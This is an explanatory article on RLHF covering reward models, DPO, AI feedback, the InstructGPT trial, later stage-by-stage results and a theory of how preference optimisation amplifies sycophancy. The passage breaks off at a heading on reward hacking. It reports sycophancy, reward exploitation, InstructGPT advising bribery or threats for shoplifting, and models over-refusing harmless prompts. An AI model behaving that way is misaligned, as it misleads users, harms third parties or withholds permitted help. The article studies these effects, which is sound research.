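# Reinforcement learning from human feedback: what it achieves for one model and what changes when models are combined

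## How RLHF works and what it means to combine models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its output. People compare the model's responses, and a second model learns to predict which response they would choose. Further training then makes the first model more likely to produce responses that the second scores highly. OpenAI used RLHF to build ChatGPT in 2022, and most developers of large language models have since adopted some form of it to make their models more helpful and less likely to help with harmful requests.

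RLHF trains one model at a time, but many products now combine several. For example, one model plans a piece of work and others carry it out, or one model checks what another has written. Making a single model behave well with RLHF does not guarantee that its good behaviour will carry over to such a system. Whether it does depends on what exactly the training optimises.

RLHF grew out of research on games and robots. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces its modern form to two independent papers from 2011. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) scaled the idea up to Atari games and simulated robots, with people choosing between video clips one or two seconds long. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) applied it to language models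 that summarise Reddit posts.

### From text predictor to assistant

A language model starts out as a base model, a network trained only to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one) in a very large body of text. Such a model continues text, which is not the same as answering a question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example using the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base model Llama 3.1 405B produced the right name, then continued with text about a governor, a senator, gambling legislation and calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, which was trained with RLHF and related methods, responded to the same prompt with two relevant sentences and stopped.

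*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the recipe that later work started from. The researchers turned OpenAI's base model GPT-3 into an assistant called InstructGPT. They hired about 40 labelers to write, rank and rate responses. The labelers first wrote good responses to prompts, called demonstrations, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts. This step, supervised fine-tuning, uses the same kind of objective as the original training. It raises the probability of each next token in the demonstration, given the tokens before it.

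As Stiennon and colleagues point out, an imitation objective does not distinguish an important error, such as an invented fact, from an unimportant one, such as the choice between two synonyms. It also trains the model to reproduce weak demonstrations along with strong ones. People were originally asked to compare results because they can often recognise a good one that they could not produce themselves.

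The next step is to collect comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues asked labelers to rank between four and nine responses to the same prompt. A ranking of $K$ responses contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so ranking nine responses gives 36 comparisons. The dataset used about 33,000 prompts.

### The reward model

Developers use the comparisons to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. They usually make it from the fine-tuned language model by replacing the final layer, which predicts a token, with one that outputs that number. Ouyang and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model even when training a 175-billion-parameter policy, partly because training a reward model of that size could be unstable.

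Labelers supply choices, not scores, so something has to connect the two. The usual link is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are two responses, and $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The left-hand side is the probability that a labeler prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$. The logistic function $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability. Christiano and colleagues compare these scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings is used to estimate the chance that one beats the other.

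Suppose the reward model scores one response 2.5 and another 1.5. The gap is 1, and $\sigma(1) = 1/(1+e^{-1}) \approx 0.73$, so the model predicts a 73% chance that a labeler prefers the first. A gap of 0 gives 50%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. The predictions depend only on the gaps, so adding 100 to every score would leave them unchanged, and a score of 2.5 has no meaning on its own. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by convention, shifting the scores so that the labelers' demonstrations averaged 0.

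Training adjusts the reward model so that its predictions fit the recorded choices. It minimises this loss:

$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ is the reward model's adjustable parameters, $D$ is the dataset of comparisons, $y_w$ is the response the labeler chose, and $y_l$ is the one the labeler rejected. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the dataset, and $\log$ is the natural logarithm. In the example above, the loss is 0.31 if the labeler chose the higher-scoring response and 1.31 if the labeler chose the other. The loss is largest when the reward model gives the rejected response a much higher score than the chosen one.

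The formula assumes that everyone chooses by the same scale and that mistakes become rare as the gap in scores widens. Neither assumption is quite true of people. Christiano and colleagues allowed for careless answers by assuming that a labeler responds at random 10% of the time, even when one clip is obviously better. Disagreement between labelers is harder to handle, because when people reliably want different things, the fitted score is a compromise between them.

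### Reinforcement learning against the score

The last step returns to the language model, now called the policy: a rule that gives each possible response a probability for a given prompt. Training searches for parameters $\phi$ of the policy that maximise

$$J(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q,\; y\sim \pi_\phi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\, r_\theta(x,y) \;-\; \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} \,\right]$$

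where $Q$ is the collection of training prompts, $\pi_\phi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the policy gives to response $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the starting model, the one from supervised fine-tuning, gives to the same response. The first term is the reward. The second is the KL penalty, after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. The logarithm in the formula, averaged over the policy's responses, is exactly that divergence.

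If the starting model gives a response a probability of 0.01 and the policy now gives it 0.10, the natural logarithm of the ratio is about 2.3. With a weight $\beta$ of 0.1, the response loses 0.23 points of reward. The shift is worthwhile only if the reward model scores the response highly enough to offset this penalty.

According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty discourages the policy from collapsing onto one kind of response. It also keeps the policy's output close to the sort of text on which the reward model was fitted and is therefore reasonably accurate. A smaller $\beta$ lets training optimise the score harder. We can measure this optimisation pressure by $\lambda = 1/\beta$, and too much of it can make responses worse even as their scores rise. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use $\beta$ for our $\lambda$, so in their formulas a larger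 $\beta$ means more pressure.

The training loop samples a prompt, has the policy write a response, scores it with the reward model, and adjusts the policy's parameters so that the tokens of better-than-expected responses become more probable. Ouyang and colleagues did this with an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) on about 31,000 prompts. They also tried adding a term that rewards good prediction of ordinary text, because RLHF alone had weakened some of the model's other skills. Labelers don't compare responses during this loop. The reward model's scores replace their judgments, so the policy's improvement is measured by those scores.

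A system can also use the reward model without training the policy further. In best-of-*N* sampling, the policy writes *N* responses and the system returns the one the reward model scores highest. This also optimises against a learned preference, with *N* playing the role of $\lambda$.

### What developers have added since 2022

The reinforcement learning step is expensive and temperamental. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way round it. Their starting point is that the objective $J$ has an exact solution:

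$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The best policy $\pi^*$ takes the starting model's probabilities, multiplies each by a factor that grows with the reward, and divides by $Z(x)$ so that they add up to 1. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, since it is a sum over every possible response. But one can solve the equation for the reward, which gives $r(x,y) = \beta\log\big(\pi^*(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big) + \beta \log Z(x)$. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference the $Z(x)$ terms cancel. Putting the result into the reward model's loss yields a loss for the policy itself:

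$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(h_\phi(x,y_w) - h_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad h_\phi(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_\phi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $h_\phi(x,y)$ is the reward that the policy's own probabilities imply, without the $Z(x)$ term.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) has the same goal as RLHF and uses the same comparisons, but it needs no separate reward model and no sampling during training. Rafailov and colleagues tested it on models of up to 6 billion parameters, and it did as well as PPO or better. Groups without the budget for full RLHF quickly adopted it, although Lambert judges that reinforcement learning still tends to produce the better model when a developer can afford it.

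A second change is to have an AI model compare responses in place of people. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) did this for harmlessness, guiding the model with about ten written principles. The researchers began with a model that RLHF had trained only to be helpful. Given a harmful request, it wrote a response, then repeatedly criticised the response against a principle and rewrote it. The researchers fine-tuned a model on the final versions. That model then wrote pairs of responses, and an AI judge picked the one in each pair that better fitted a principle. The researchers trained the reward model on these choices and on human comparisons for helpfulness, then applied reinforcement learning as usual. Crowd workers preferred the resulting model to models trained on human labels for harmlessness.

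Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs a dollar or more and an AI comparison less than a cent. He also describes human data as noisy but not strongly biased, and AI data as less noisy but strongly biased, so training can systematically pass an AI judge's quirks on to the model. A more recent variant of AI feedback gives the judge a rubric, which is a checklist written for the particular prompt.

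The third addition drops preferences wherever a program can check the result. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a response earns a reward if its answer to a math problem matches the reference answer or its code passes the tests. The objective can keep the same form as $J$. For example, *DéjàQ* (2026), a paper on generating training problems, keeps the KL penalty but replaces the learned score with a reward of 0 or 1. Lambert reports that many developers of reasoning models have since removed the penalty, because training runs grew longer and a checked answer is harder to exploit than a learned score.

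Reinforcement learning on automatically checkable tasks has replaced RLHF for some models. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that every training prompt allowed an unambiguous automatic check, so the developers did not need a reward model, whose noise could have dominated the training signal. More often, developers use both methods in sequence. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, gives the usual order as pretraining, training on demonstrations, training on preferences, and then reinforcement learning on checkable tasks.

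Two models from 2026 were trained with a mix of methods. NVIDIA's report *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a single stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards that covers mathematics, code, search and tool use, but also chat and safety, which in 2022 would have been trained with human comparisons. According to Lambert, its training also includes two rounds of distillation, in which one model learns to match the outputs of more than ten specialists. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports post-training aimed at the values in a written constitution. It also says that crowd workers help improve its models through preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing.

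A model described as "aligned" in a 2026 study is the product of demonstrations, human and AI preferences, checkable rewards and sometimes distillation, in proportions that leading developers do not fully disclose. Researchers cannot attribute its behaviour to RLHF alone without comparing versions of the model from before and after that stage. Results on small open models are more informative about the effects of RLHF than results on commercial ones, because researchers control each stage of training.

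### Running models together

A composed system consists of two or more models running together so that the output of one can affect what another does. Its members are often agents, meaning models with a role, tools and the ability to take several steps towards a goal. Four arrangements are common:

- A pipeline passes work along a fixed sequence, as when one model transcribes a doctor's dictation, a second summarises it and a third drafts the letter to the patient.
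- A team divides one shared task among its agents, as when a lead agent splits a software project into parts and hands them to several coding agents.
- A panel sets several models to review or debate the same question, as when three models assess an insurance claim and the majority decides.
- A population consists of agents that serve different people and meet in a shared setting, as when shoppers' agents haggle with sellers' agents in an online market.

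Real systems mix these arrangements, and a team may well include a panel of reviewers. The population differs somewhat from the others because its agents have no common task and their users' interests may conflict. Some developers average the weights of several models to merge specialist skills. This is a different operation because it produces a single model, with no communication between the originals.

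Standard RLHF has no equivalent of the connections between models in a composed system. In the set-up of Ouyang and colleagues, each training episode ends after one prompt and one response. Lambert notes that the next prompt comes from the dataset regardless of what the policy wrote. The reward therefore reflects how a response looks to a labeler, not what a second model would do with it. Newer training is less confined. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* lists work in a terminal and with other software tools, where one action changes what the model sees next, but it does not list cooperation or bargaining with other agents.

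### Guarantees and measured tendencies

A claim about a model's safety can be a guarantee or a weaker claim about a measured tendency. A guarantee holds for all inputs in a stated class. For example, if a program deletes every digit from a model's output, the system will never print a phone number in digits, whatever anyone types. A measured tendency is an average over sampled inputs, such as the finding that a model revealed a phone number in 2 of 1,000 test conversations.

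RLHF supplies only measured tendencies, not guarantees. The objective $J$ is an average over prompts and responses, so a terrible response that occurs very rarely barely lowers it. The exact solution multiplies each of the starting model's probabilities by a positive number, so no positive probability becomes zero. Even perfect optimisation would therefore make a bad response less likely without ruling it out.

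Testing can miss rare failures. If a model gives no harmful response to 1,000 randomly drawn prompts, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. For a service that handles a million prompts a day, that rate would mean about 3,000 failures daily. Test results also average over the judgments of people who sometimes disagree. Ouyang and colleagues tested InstructGPT mainly by asking labelers to judge its responses to prompts from customers absent from the training data, and the labelers who produced that data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that the models were "neither fully aligned nor fully safe".

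A measurement of a model's tendencies also depends on the kind of input used. InstructGPT's test prompts, for example, came from people using OpenAI's service. A model in a pipeline or team receives much of its input from other models, whose messages may differ from customers' requests in length, tone, content and apparent authority. A low failure rate on customers' prompts is some evidence about how the model will handle those messages, but only testing it on such messages can establish its failure rate on them.

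## The 2022 InstructGPT trial and what it established

Early work on RLHF for language models mostly covered single tasks, such as summarising. OpenAI's InstructGPT project tested the method on the wide mix of requests that customers send. The models are now obsolete, but many later claims about RLHF rest on the kind of comparison the project used.

### Design

Ouyang and colleagues trained models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. They compared several treatments of the same base model:

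- GPT-3 with no further training
- GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt, meaning some worked examples placed before the request
- GPT-3 fine-tuned on the labelers' demonstrations alone
- GPT-3 after demonstrations, comparisons and reinforcement learning. The version called InstructGPT also received some training on ordinary text during the last step.

Labelers wrote most of the demonstration prompts, because customers rarely sent GPT-3 plain instructions at the time. Most prompts for the later steps came from the Playground, a web page where customers could try OpenAI's models. Nearly half of the comparison prompts were requests for a piece of writing, such as a story or an advertisement. About 96% of the data was in English. The test set held about 3,200 prompts from new customers.

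The labelers had passed a screening test that checked how well they spotted sensitive content, how often they agreed with the researchers' rankings, and how carefully they responded to delicate prompts. Their instructions later changed, so they put helpfulness to the user first when producing training data but truthfulness and harmlessness first when judging the final models. The final evaluation therefore used a somewhat different standard from the one the reward model had learned.

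### What the labelers preferred

Labelers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85 ± 3% of the time, and to GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt 71 ± 4% of the time. They even preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which is more than 100 times larger.

These figures combine the effects of RLHF and the demonstrations. Comparing InstructGPT with the model trained on demonstrations alone better measures what the comparisons added. InstructGPT beat that model 73.4% of the time, whereas we would expect about 50% if learning from comparisons had added nothing.

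Part of InstructGPT's advantage came from training on requests like the ones customers made. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large collections of academic language tasks. Labelers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time. Academic collections contain a lot of classification and question answering, which made up only about 18% of customers' requests.

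Training the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3, although this figure leaves out the cost of the labelers.

### Truthfulness, toxicity and bias

On tasks where the response should use only information in the prompt, such as summarising an article, InstructGPT invented content 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It also gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. Automatic scoring suggested a larger gain, from 25% to 69% for the biggest models, but Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that this was an overestimate. The smallest InstructGPT model did slightly worse on TruthfulQA than GPT-3 of the same size.

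InstructGPT's toxicity relative to GPT-3 depended on the prompt. When the prompt asked for respectful text, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3, but without that request the advantage disappeared. When the prompt asked for "maximally biased and offensive language", InstructGPT was more toxic. Its largest version averaged 0.40 on an automatic toxicity scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.29 for GPT-3. Training had made the model better at following instructions about tone, including instructions to be offensive.

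InstructGPT was no less biased than GPT-3 on two test sets. The tests used pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as whether a mechanic is "he" or "she", and measured how strongly the model favoured one over the other. Asking InstructGPT to be respectful strengthened its preferences on both sets. Ouyang and colleagues found no clear pattern in these preferences. The model seemed to become more certain of its choices whether or not they matched a stereotype.

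### Losses on standard benchmarks

RLHF made the model worse at several tasks that customers' prompts rarely covered. Ouyang and colleagues call this an "alignment tax". The scores below are for the largest models, with a few worked examples in each prompt.

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | Demonstrations only | RLHF | RLHF with ordinary text mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD v2 (reading comprehension) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
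| DROP (reasoning about a passage) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (common-sense completion) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

The remedy was to mix the reinforcement learning updates, which pushed the model towards higher reward, with updates that trained it to predict samples of GPT-3's original training text. This recovered most of the lost performance. A stronger KL penalty did not work as well. In tests on the smallest model, even a penalty 100 times the usual size failed to restore the SQuAD and DROP scores, and it sharply reduced the reward.

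The repair did not fully restore performance on DROP. Without worked examples in the prompt, the largest InstructGPT scored 15.2, against 27.5 for GPT-3. The model trained only on demonstrations scored 15.8, so reinforcement learning was probably not the main cause of the loss.

Mixing ordinary text into the training raised the SQuAD score by 18 points but made little difference to labelers' preferences. A large loss of ability can therefore go unnoticed in a preference test if the prompts rarely require that ability.

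### New labelers, languages and code

A model could win such a trial by learning the tastes of the people who trained it. To check this, Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group of labelers who had not produced training data or taken a screening test. This second group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the first.

The researchers also split the original labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. The reward models predicted the choices of the labelers they were trained on 72.4% of the time and those of the left-out group 69.6% of the time. This is good evidence that the learned preferences were not peculiar to a few individuals, but weaker evidence about the wider public, since all the labelers came through two suppliers, Upwork and Scale AI.

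The evidence that InstructGPT can follow instructions in other languages and about code is anecdotal, because the researchers picked prompts to illustrate this behaviour and did not measure how often it occurred. When asked in French for a story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced more story prompts, while InstructGPT wrote the story in French. InstructGPT wrote mostly in English when asked for the same story in Swedish, and it gave a plausible but slightly wrong explanation of a piece of code. But other languages and code made up a tiny share of the training data, so the examples suggest that instruction-following can extend to inputs that labelers barely covered.

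### Whose preferences, and which harms

Labelers often disagreed. The agreement rate was 73% in the first group and 77% in the second. For most comparisons, the researchers paid only one person for an opinion, so they could not tell which prompts labelers disagreed about.

The researchers and OpenAI's customers shaped the result along with the labelers. The researchers wrote the instructions and settled difficult cases in a shared chat room. The customers supplied most of the prompts, and OpenAI had drawn those customers from a waiting list that began with its own employees. Of the 19 labelers who answered a survey, three quarters were under 35, and the most common nationalities were Filipino, Bangladeshi and American. Ouyang and colleagues say that they aligned the model to this particular group and do not claim that it was the right one.

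InstructGPT usually complied with harmful requests because its training instructions put helpfulness first. When a user asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, GPT-3 gave a list of unrelated questions, while InstructGPT suggested switching bar codes and bribing or threatening an employee. The researchers left refusals to later work.

Harm was also hard to measure. Early in the project, labelers marked whether each response was potentially harmful, but they saw only the prompt and the response, so they had to guess too much about how someone would use the text. Toxic text does damage in a customer chatbot, for example, but it can be useful for training a toxicity filter. The researchers therefore replaced the question with narrower ones, such as whether a response denigrated a protected group or encouraged violence. Most of these problems were too rare in responses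 to customers' prompts for the trial to detect any difference between models.

Ouyang and colleagues list other errors that remained:

- InstructGPT tended to accept false premises. Asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories.
- It hedged on simple questions, such as what happens to a pumpkin hit by a cannonball. The researchers suspect that this came from telling labelers to reward humility.
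- It did worse when an instruction contained several constraints at once.
- It still invented facts, and it sometimes produced sexual or violent content that nobody had asked for.

### What the trial supports

The trial supports a fairly narrow conclusion. On prompts like those sent to OpenAI's Playground around 2021, the labelers preferred InstructGPT's responses on average, and the model invented less content. Comparing InstructGPT with the model trained only on demonstrations makes it reasonable to credit RLHF with much of the gain in preference.

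For each judgment, a person read one response, with no other model involved, so the trial did not measure how InstructGPT would have behaved when combined with other models.

### Preference tuning measured stage by stage

Some recent open projects publish separate scores for each stage of training. In their reports, preference tuning helps most with open-ended chat and has mixed effects on safety. It can also prepare a model for later reinforcement learning.

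The most detailed measurements come from Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, a report from the Allen Institute for AI. The institute released the models' training data along with versions saved after each stage. These are the scores for the 32-billion-parameter chat model:

| Test | After demonstrations | After preference tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
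| AlpacaEval 2 (chat, scored by an AI judge) | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 8.2 | 23.3 | 57.9 |
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 87.7 | 87.3 | 88.8 |
| IFBench (unfamiliar checkable instructions) | 29.7 | 36.3 | 39.7 |
| Safety tests | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |

Preference tuning raised the chat score by more than 27 points, and reinforcement learning then lowered it by about 10. The safety score was already high after training on demonstrations and fell by 3 points during preference tuning. For the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, preference tuning hardly changed the safety score (64.8 to 65.3), while an extended run of reinforcement learning raised it to 83.6.

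The gain in mathematics is more surprising. The practical guide *What Broke & Why* describes preference tuning as good at shaping taste and poor at shaping correctness, and notes that developers of reasoning models and agents often skip it. The data probably explains the difference. For many prompts, Ettinger and colleagues took one response from a strong model and one from a much weaker model, and used DPO to train Olmo to prefer the first. For the chat model, they added pairs chosen by an AI judge. They did not ask people to compare responses. Much of this data reflects differences in competence, whereas InstructGPT's comparisons recorded what labelers liked.

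The improvement depended on the contrast between the two responses. Training a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model to imitate the strong model's responses lowered its average score across ten benchmarks from 70.3 to 64.5. Training it on the pairs instead raised the average to 72.9.

*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) points out that each stage starts from whatever the previous one produced, so scores from a single sequence of stages cannot separate a stage's own effect from the effects of earlier stages. Ettinger and colleagues partly address this by running reinforcement learning on the 7-billion-parameter model both with and without preference tuning first. The average score was 74.1 with preference tuning and 71.9 without, although each figure comes from a single run.

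Other reports find a similar gain in chat, sometimes with more refusals. In *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on an open model family, preference tuning after reinforcement learning raised the AlpacaEval score by 12.1 points for the 8-billion-parameter model and 33.5 points for the 70-billion-parameter one, and improved tool use by about 13 points in both. The models also began to refuse many more harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones over this stage and a final one that trained them on a written charter. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) measured the factual accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 chat model at each training stage. After preference tuning, the model made more claims that the evidence supported, but it also declined to answer more often.

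*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), from Amazon, is a recent example closer to the 2022 recipe. It describes eight stages of training, with RLHF as the last. The researchers used an existing open reward model and collected no new human judgments. As scored by an AI judge, RLHF raised the model's win rate from 83.1% to 89.1% on difficult chat prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing. The mathematics and instruction-following scores that the researchers monitored moved by at most 1.3 points, a much smaller side effect than the losses of 2022.

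Chang and colleagues put RLHF last because a learned reward is the easiest kind to exploit, and a short, late stage limits the opportunity. One set of prompts they tried made scientific reasoning and instruction-following worse. They also excluded prompts that involved work as an agent, because the reward model could not reliably detect whether a response met complex requirements. They intended the stage to make responses more harmless as well as more helpful, but none of their benchmarks measures harmlessness.

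## Mathematical results on optimising a learned preference

Measurements on InstructGPT and Olmo 3 show how preference tuning changed those models. The RLHF objective also has an exact solution, which researchers can use to calculate how tuning changes any starting model. Most of their results assume unlimited comparisons and an algorithm that finds the true optimum, so more data or a better optimiser would not fix a failure that remains under these assumptions.

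### How the reward reweights the starting model

Written in terms of the optimisation pressure $\lambda = 1/\beta$, the exact solution is

$$\pi_\lambda(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{\lambda r(x,y)}}{Z_\lambda(x)}, \qquad Z_\lambda(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)}\big[e^{\lambda r(x,y)}\big]$$

If one response scores one point higher than another, training multiplies the ratio of its probability to the other's by 2.7 at $\lambda = 1$ and by 55 at $\lambda = 4$.

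Shapira and colleagues used this formula to work out when a behaviour becomes more common. Let $g(x,y)$ be 1 if a response shows the behaviour and 0 if it does not, so that the average of $g$ is the behaviour's frequency. The derivation takes three steps:

1. Under the tuned policy, the frequency is $\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[g\,e^{\lambda r}]/Z_\lambda$, where $\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}$ is an average over the starting model's responses.
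2. Subtracting the starting frequency $\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[g]$ gives a change of $\big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[g\,e^{\lambda r}] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[g]\,Z_\lambda\big)/Z_\lambda$.
3. Since $Z_\lambda$ is itself the average of $e^{\lambda r}$, the numerator is the covariance of $g$ and $e^{\lambda r}$, a measure of how far the two rise and fall together.

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[g] = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}_{\text{ref}}\big(g,\, e^{\lambda r}\big)}{Z_\lambda}$$

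Because $Z_\lambda$ is always positive, the behaviour becomes more common exactly when it is positively correlated with exponentiated reward across the starting model's responses. This holds for any behaviour, but Shapira and colleagues focus on sycophancy, which they define as endorsing a false belief that the user has stated or implied.

Suppose a user states a false belief. The starting model agrees in 30% of its responses, which receive a reward of 1.0, and corrects the user in the other 70%, which receive 0.5. At $\lambda = 2$, the agreeing responses have a total weight of $0.3 \times e^{2} \approx 2.22$ and the corrections $0.7 \times e^{1} \approx 1.90$, so the model now agrees in $2.22/4.12$, or 54%, of its responses. At $\lambda = 4$ it agrees in 76%. The average reward rises from 0.65 to 0.77 and then 0.88, so a developer who watched only the reward would see steady improvement.

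The starting model matters as much as the reward. If the starting model had agreed only 1% of the time, the same reward at $\lambda = 4$ would have raised agreement to about 7%. Training has little sycophancy to amplify when the model is confident of the facts, whatever the user believes.

Real rewards also vary within each group of responses, and then more pressure can reverse the effect. Low pressure favours the group with the higher average reward, but at high pressure the exponential puts most of the weight on the few highest-scoring responses. Shapira and colleagues construct a case where these two effects favour different groups. To illustrate with simple numbers, suppose every agreeing response scores 1, while 99% of corrections score 0 and the remaining 1% score 3. Starting from 30%, agreement rises to 39% at $\lambda = 2$ but falls below 10% at $\lambda = 3$, where the rare high-scoring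 corrections receive most of the weight. A trend measured at low pressure therefore may not continue with further training.

A similar theorem holds for best-of-*N* sampling, where only the rank of the rewards matters, not their size. If every agreeing response scores even slightly higher than every correction, the system returns a correction only when all *N* samples are corrections. If 30% of responses agree at the start and *N* = 4, the system returns an agreeing response $1 - 0.7^4$ of the time, which is again 76%.

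### From labelers' choices to the reward gap

Optimisation only amplifies a gap in reward that already exists. In the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between two responses is the logarithm of the odds that a labeler chooses one over the other. A gap of 0.5 therefore means that labelers chose the agreeing response about 62% of the time. At $\lambda = 4$, this fairly mild preference raises agreement from 30% to 76%.

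More generally, Shapira and colleagues show that the average reward of agreeing responses minus that of correcting responses equals the average log-odds that the agreeing response wins, taken over all pairs that contain one of each. The kind of response that wins more often can therefore have the lower average reward. Suppose 90% of agreeing responses beat a correction 60% of the time, and the other 10% win only 1% of the time. Labelers then choose agreement in 54% of comparisons, but its average reward is about 0.1 lower, because log-odds give the lopsided defeats more weight than the narrow wins.

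The equality assumes that the Bradley-Terry model fits the labelers' choices. When it doesn't, we can still predict the direction of the gap if the labelers' bias towards agreement is large compared with the model's errors. Shapira and colleagues also give a counterexample in which the labelers have a smaller bias towards agreement and the fitted reward is biased against it.

They suggest two reasons why labelers might favour agreement. A response that supports the user may seem kinder, even to a labeler who knows the user is wrong. Or the labeler may share the user's misconception. If the second reason is important, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the responses, as happens when a company trains a model on users' ratings of their own conversations. They did not test this conjecture. Neither bias has to favour one side of a dispute, so balancing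 a dataset between opposing opinions would not necessarily remove it.

### A penalty for agreement

If developers cannot remove the bias from the comparisons, they could correct the reward instead. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty $c(x)$ from the reward of any response that endorses a false belief:

$$c(x) = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{1}{\lambda}\log\frac{m_1(x)}{m_0(x)}\right\}$$

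Here $m_1$ is the average of $e^{\lambda r}$ over the starting model's agreeing responses, and $m_0$ is the same average over its corrections. In the example with rewards of 1.0 and 0.5, the penalty is 0.5 at every level of pressure, and agreement stays at 30%. This penalty produces the policy closest in KL divergence to the ordinary RLHF result among all policies that agree no more often than the starting model. That policy therefore keeps as much as possible of whatever else the model learned from the reward.

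The correction only prevents sycophancy from increasing, so a starting model that is already sycophantic stays that way. It also depends on knowing which training prompts contain a false belief and which responses endorse it. A response can endorse a belief through framing or emphasis, and a policy trained against an imperfect detector may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. A separate penalty for each prompt would take a lot of computation and might not carry over to new prompts, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty for all of them. They did not test either version, but they cite an earlier experiment in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-*N* sampling. Nobody has yet measured whether the minimal penalty preserves more of RLHF's benefits than a cruder one. Cheng (2026), in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, proposes the more radical change of training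 models mainly on what people reject, but offers no experiments.

Shapira and colleagues did test the amplification theory. They used factual questions with either a mistaken guess by the user or a challenge such as "Are you sure?" added. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses by instructing a model to agree with the user and 64 by instructing it to correct the user, then scored them with public reward models of roughly 0.4 to 7 billion parameters. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on 30–40% of prompts. The largest reward model did about as badly as the smallest.

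They then applied best-of-*N* sampling to a different model. As *N* grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement had received the higher reward and fell on those where correction had, as the theory predicts. A version of that model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than the version before it, although this compares only one pair of models. The main weakness is that the two instructions may have produced responses that differed in tone as well as in agreement, so some of the measured gap could come from a reward model giving higher scores to an encouraging style.

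The theory treats each prompt separately and assumes that training reaches the exact optimum. In practice, a model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so a habit learned on some prompts can spread to others, and developers usually stop training well before the optimum. The formula is therefore best read as predicting the direction in which a policy will drift. It does not depend on who wrote the prompt, so a false belief stated by another model would have the same effect if the learned reward also favours agreement in that case.

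### When a proxy reward can be hacked

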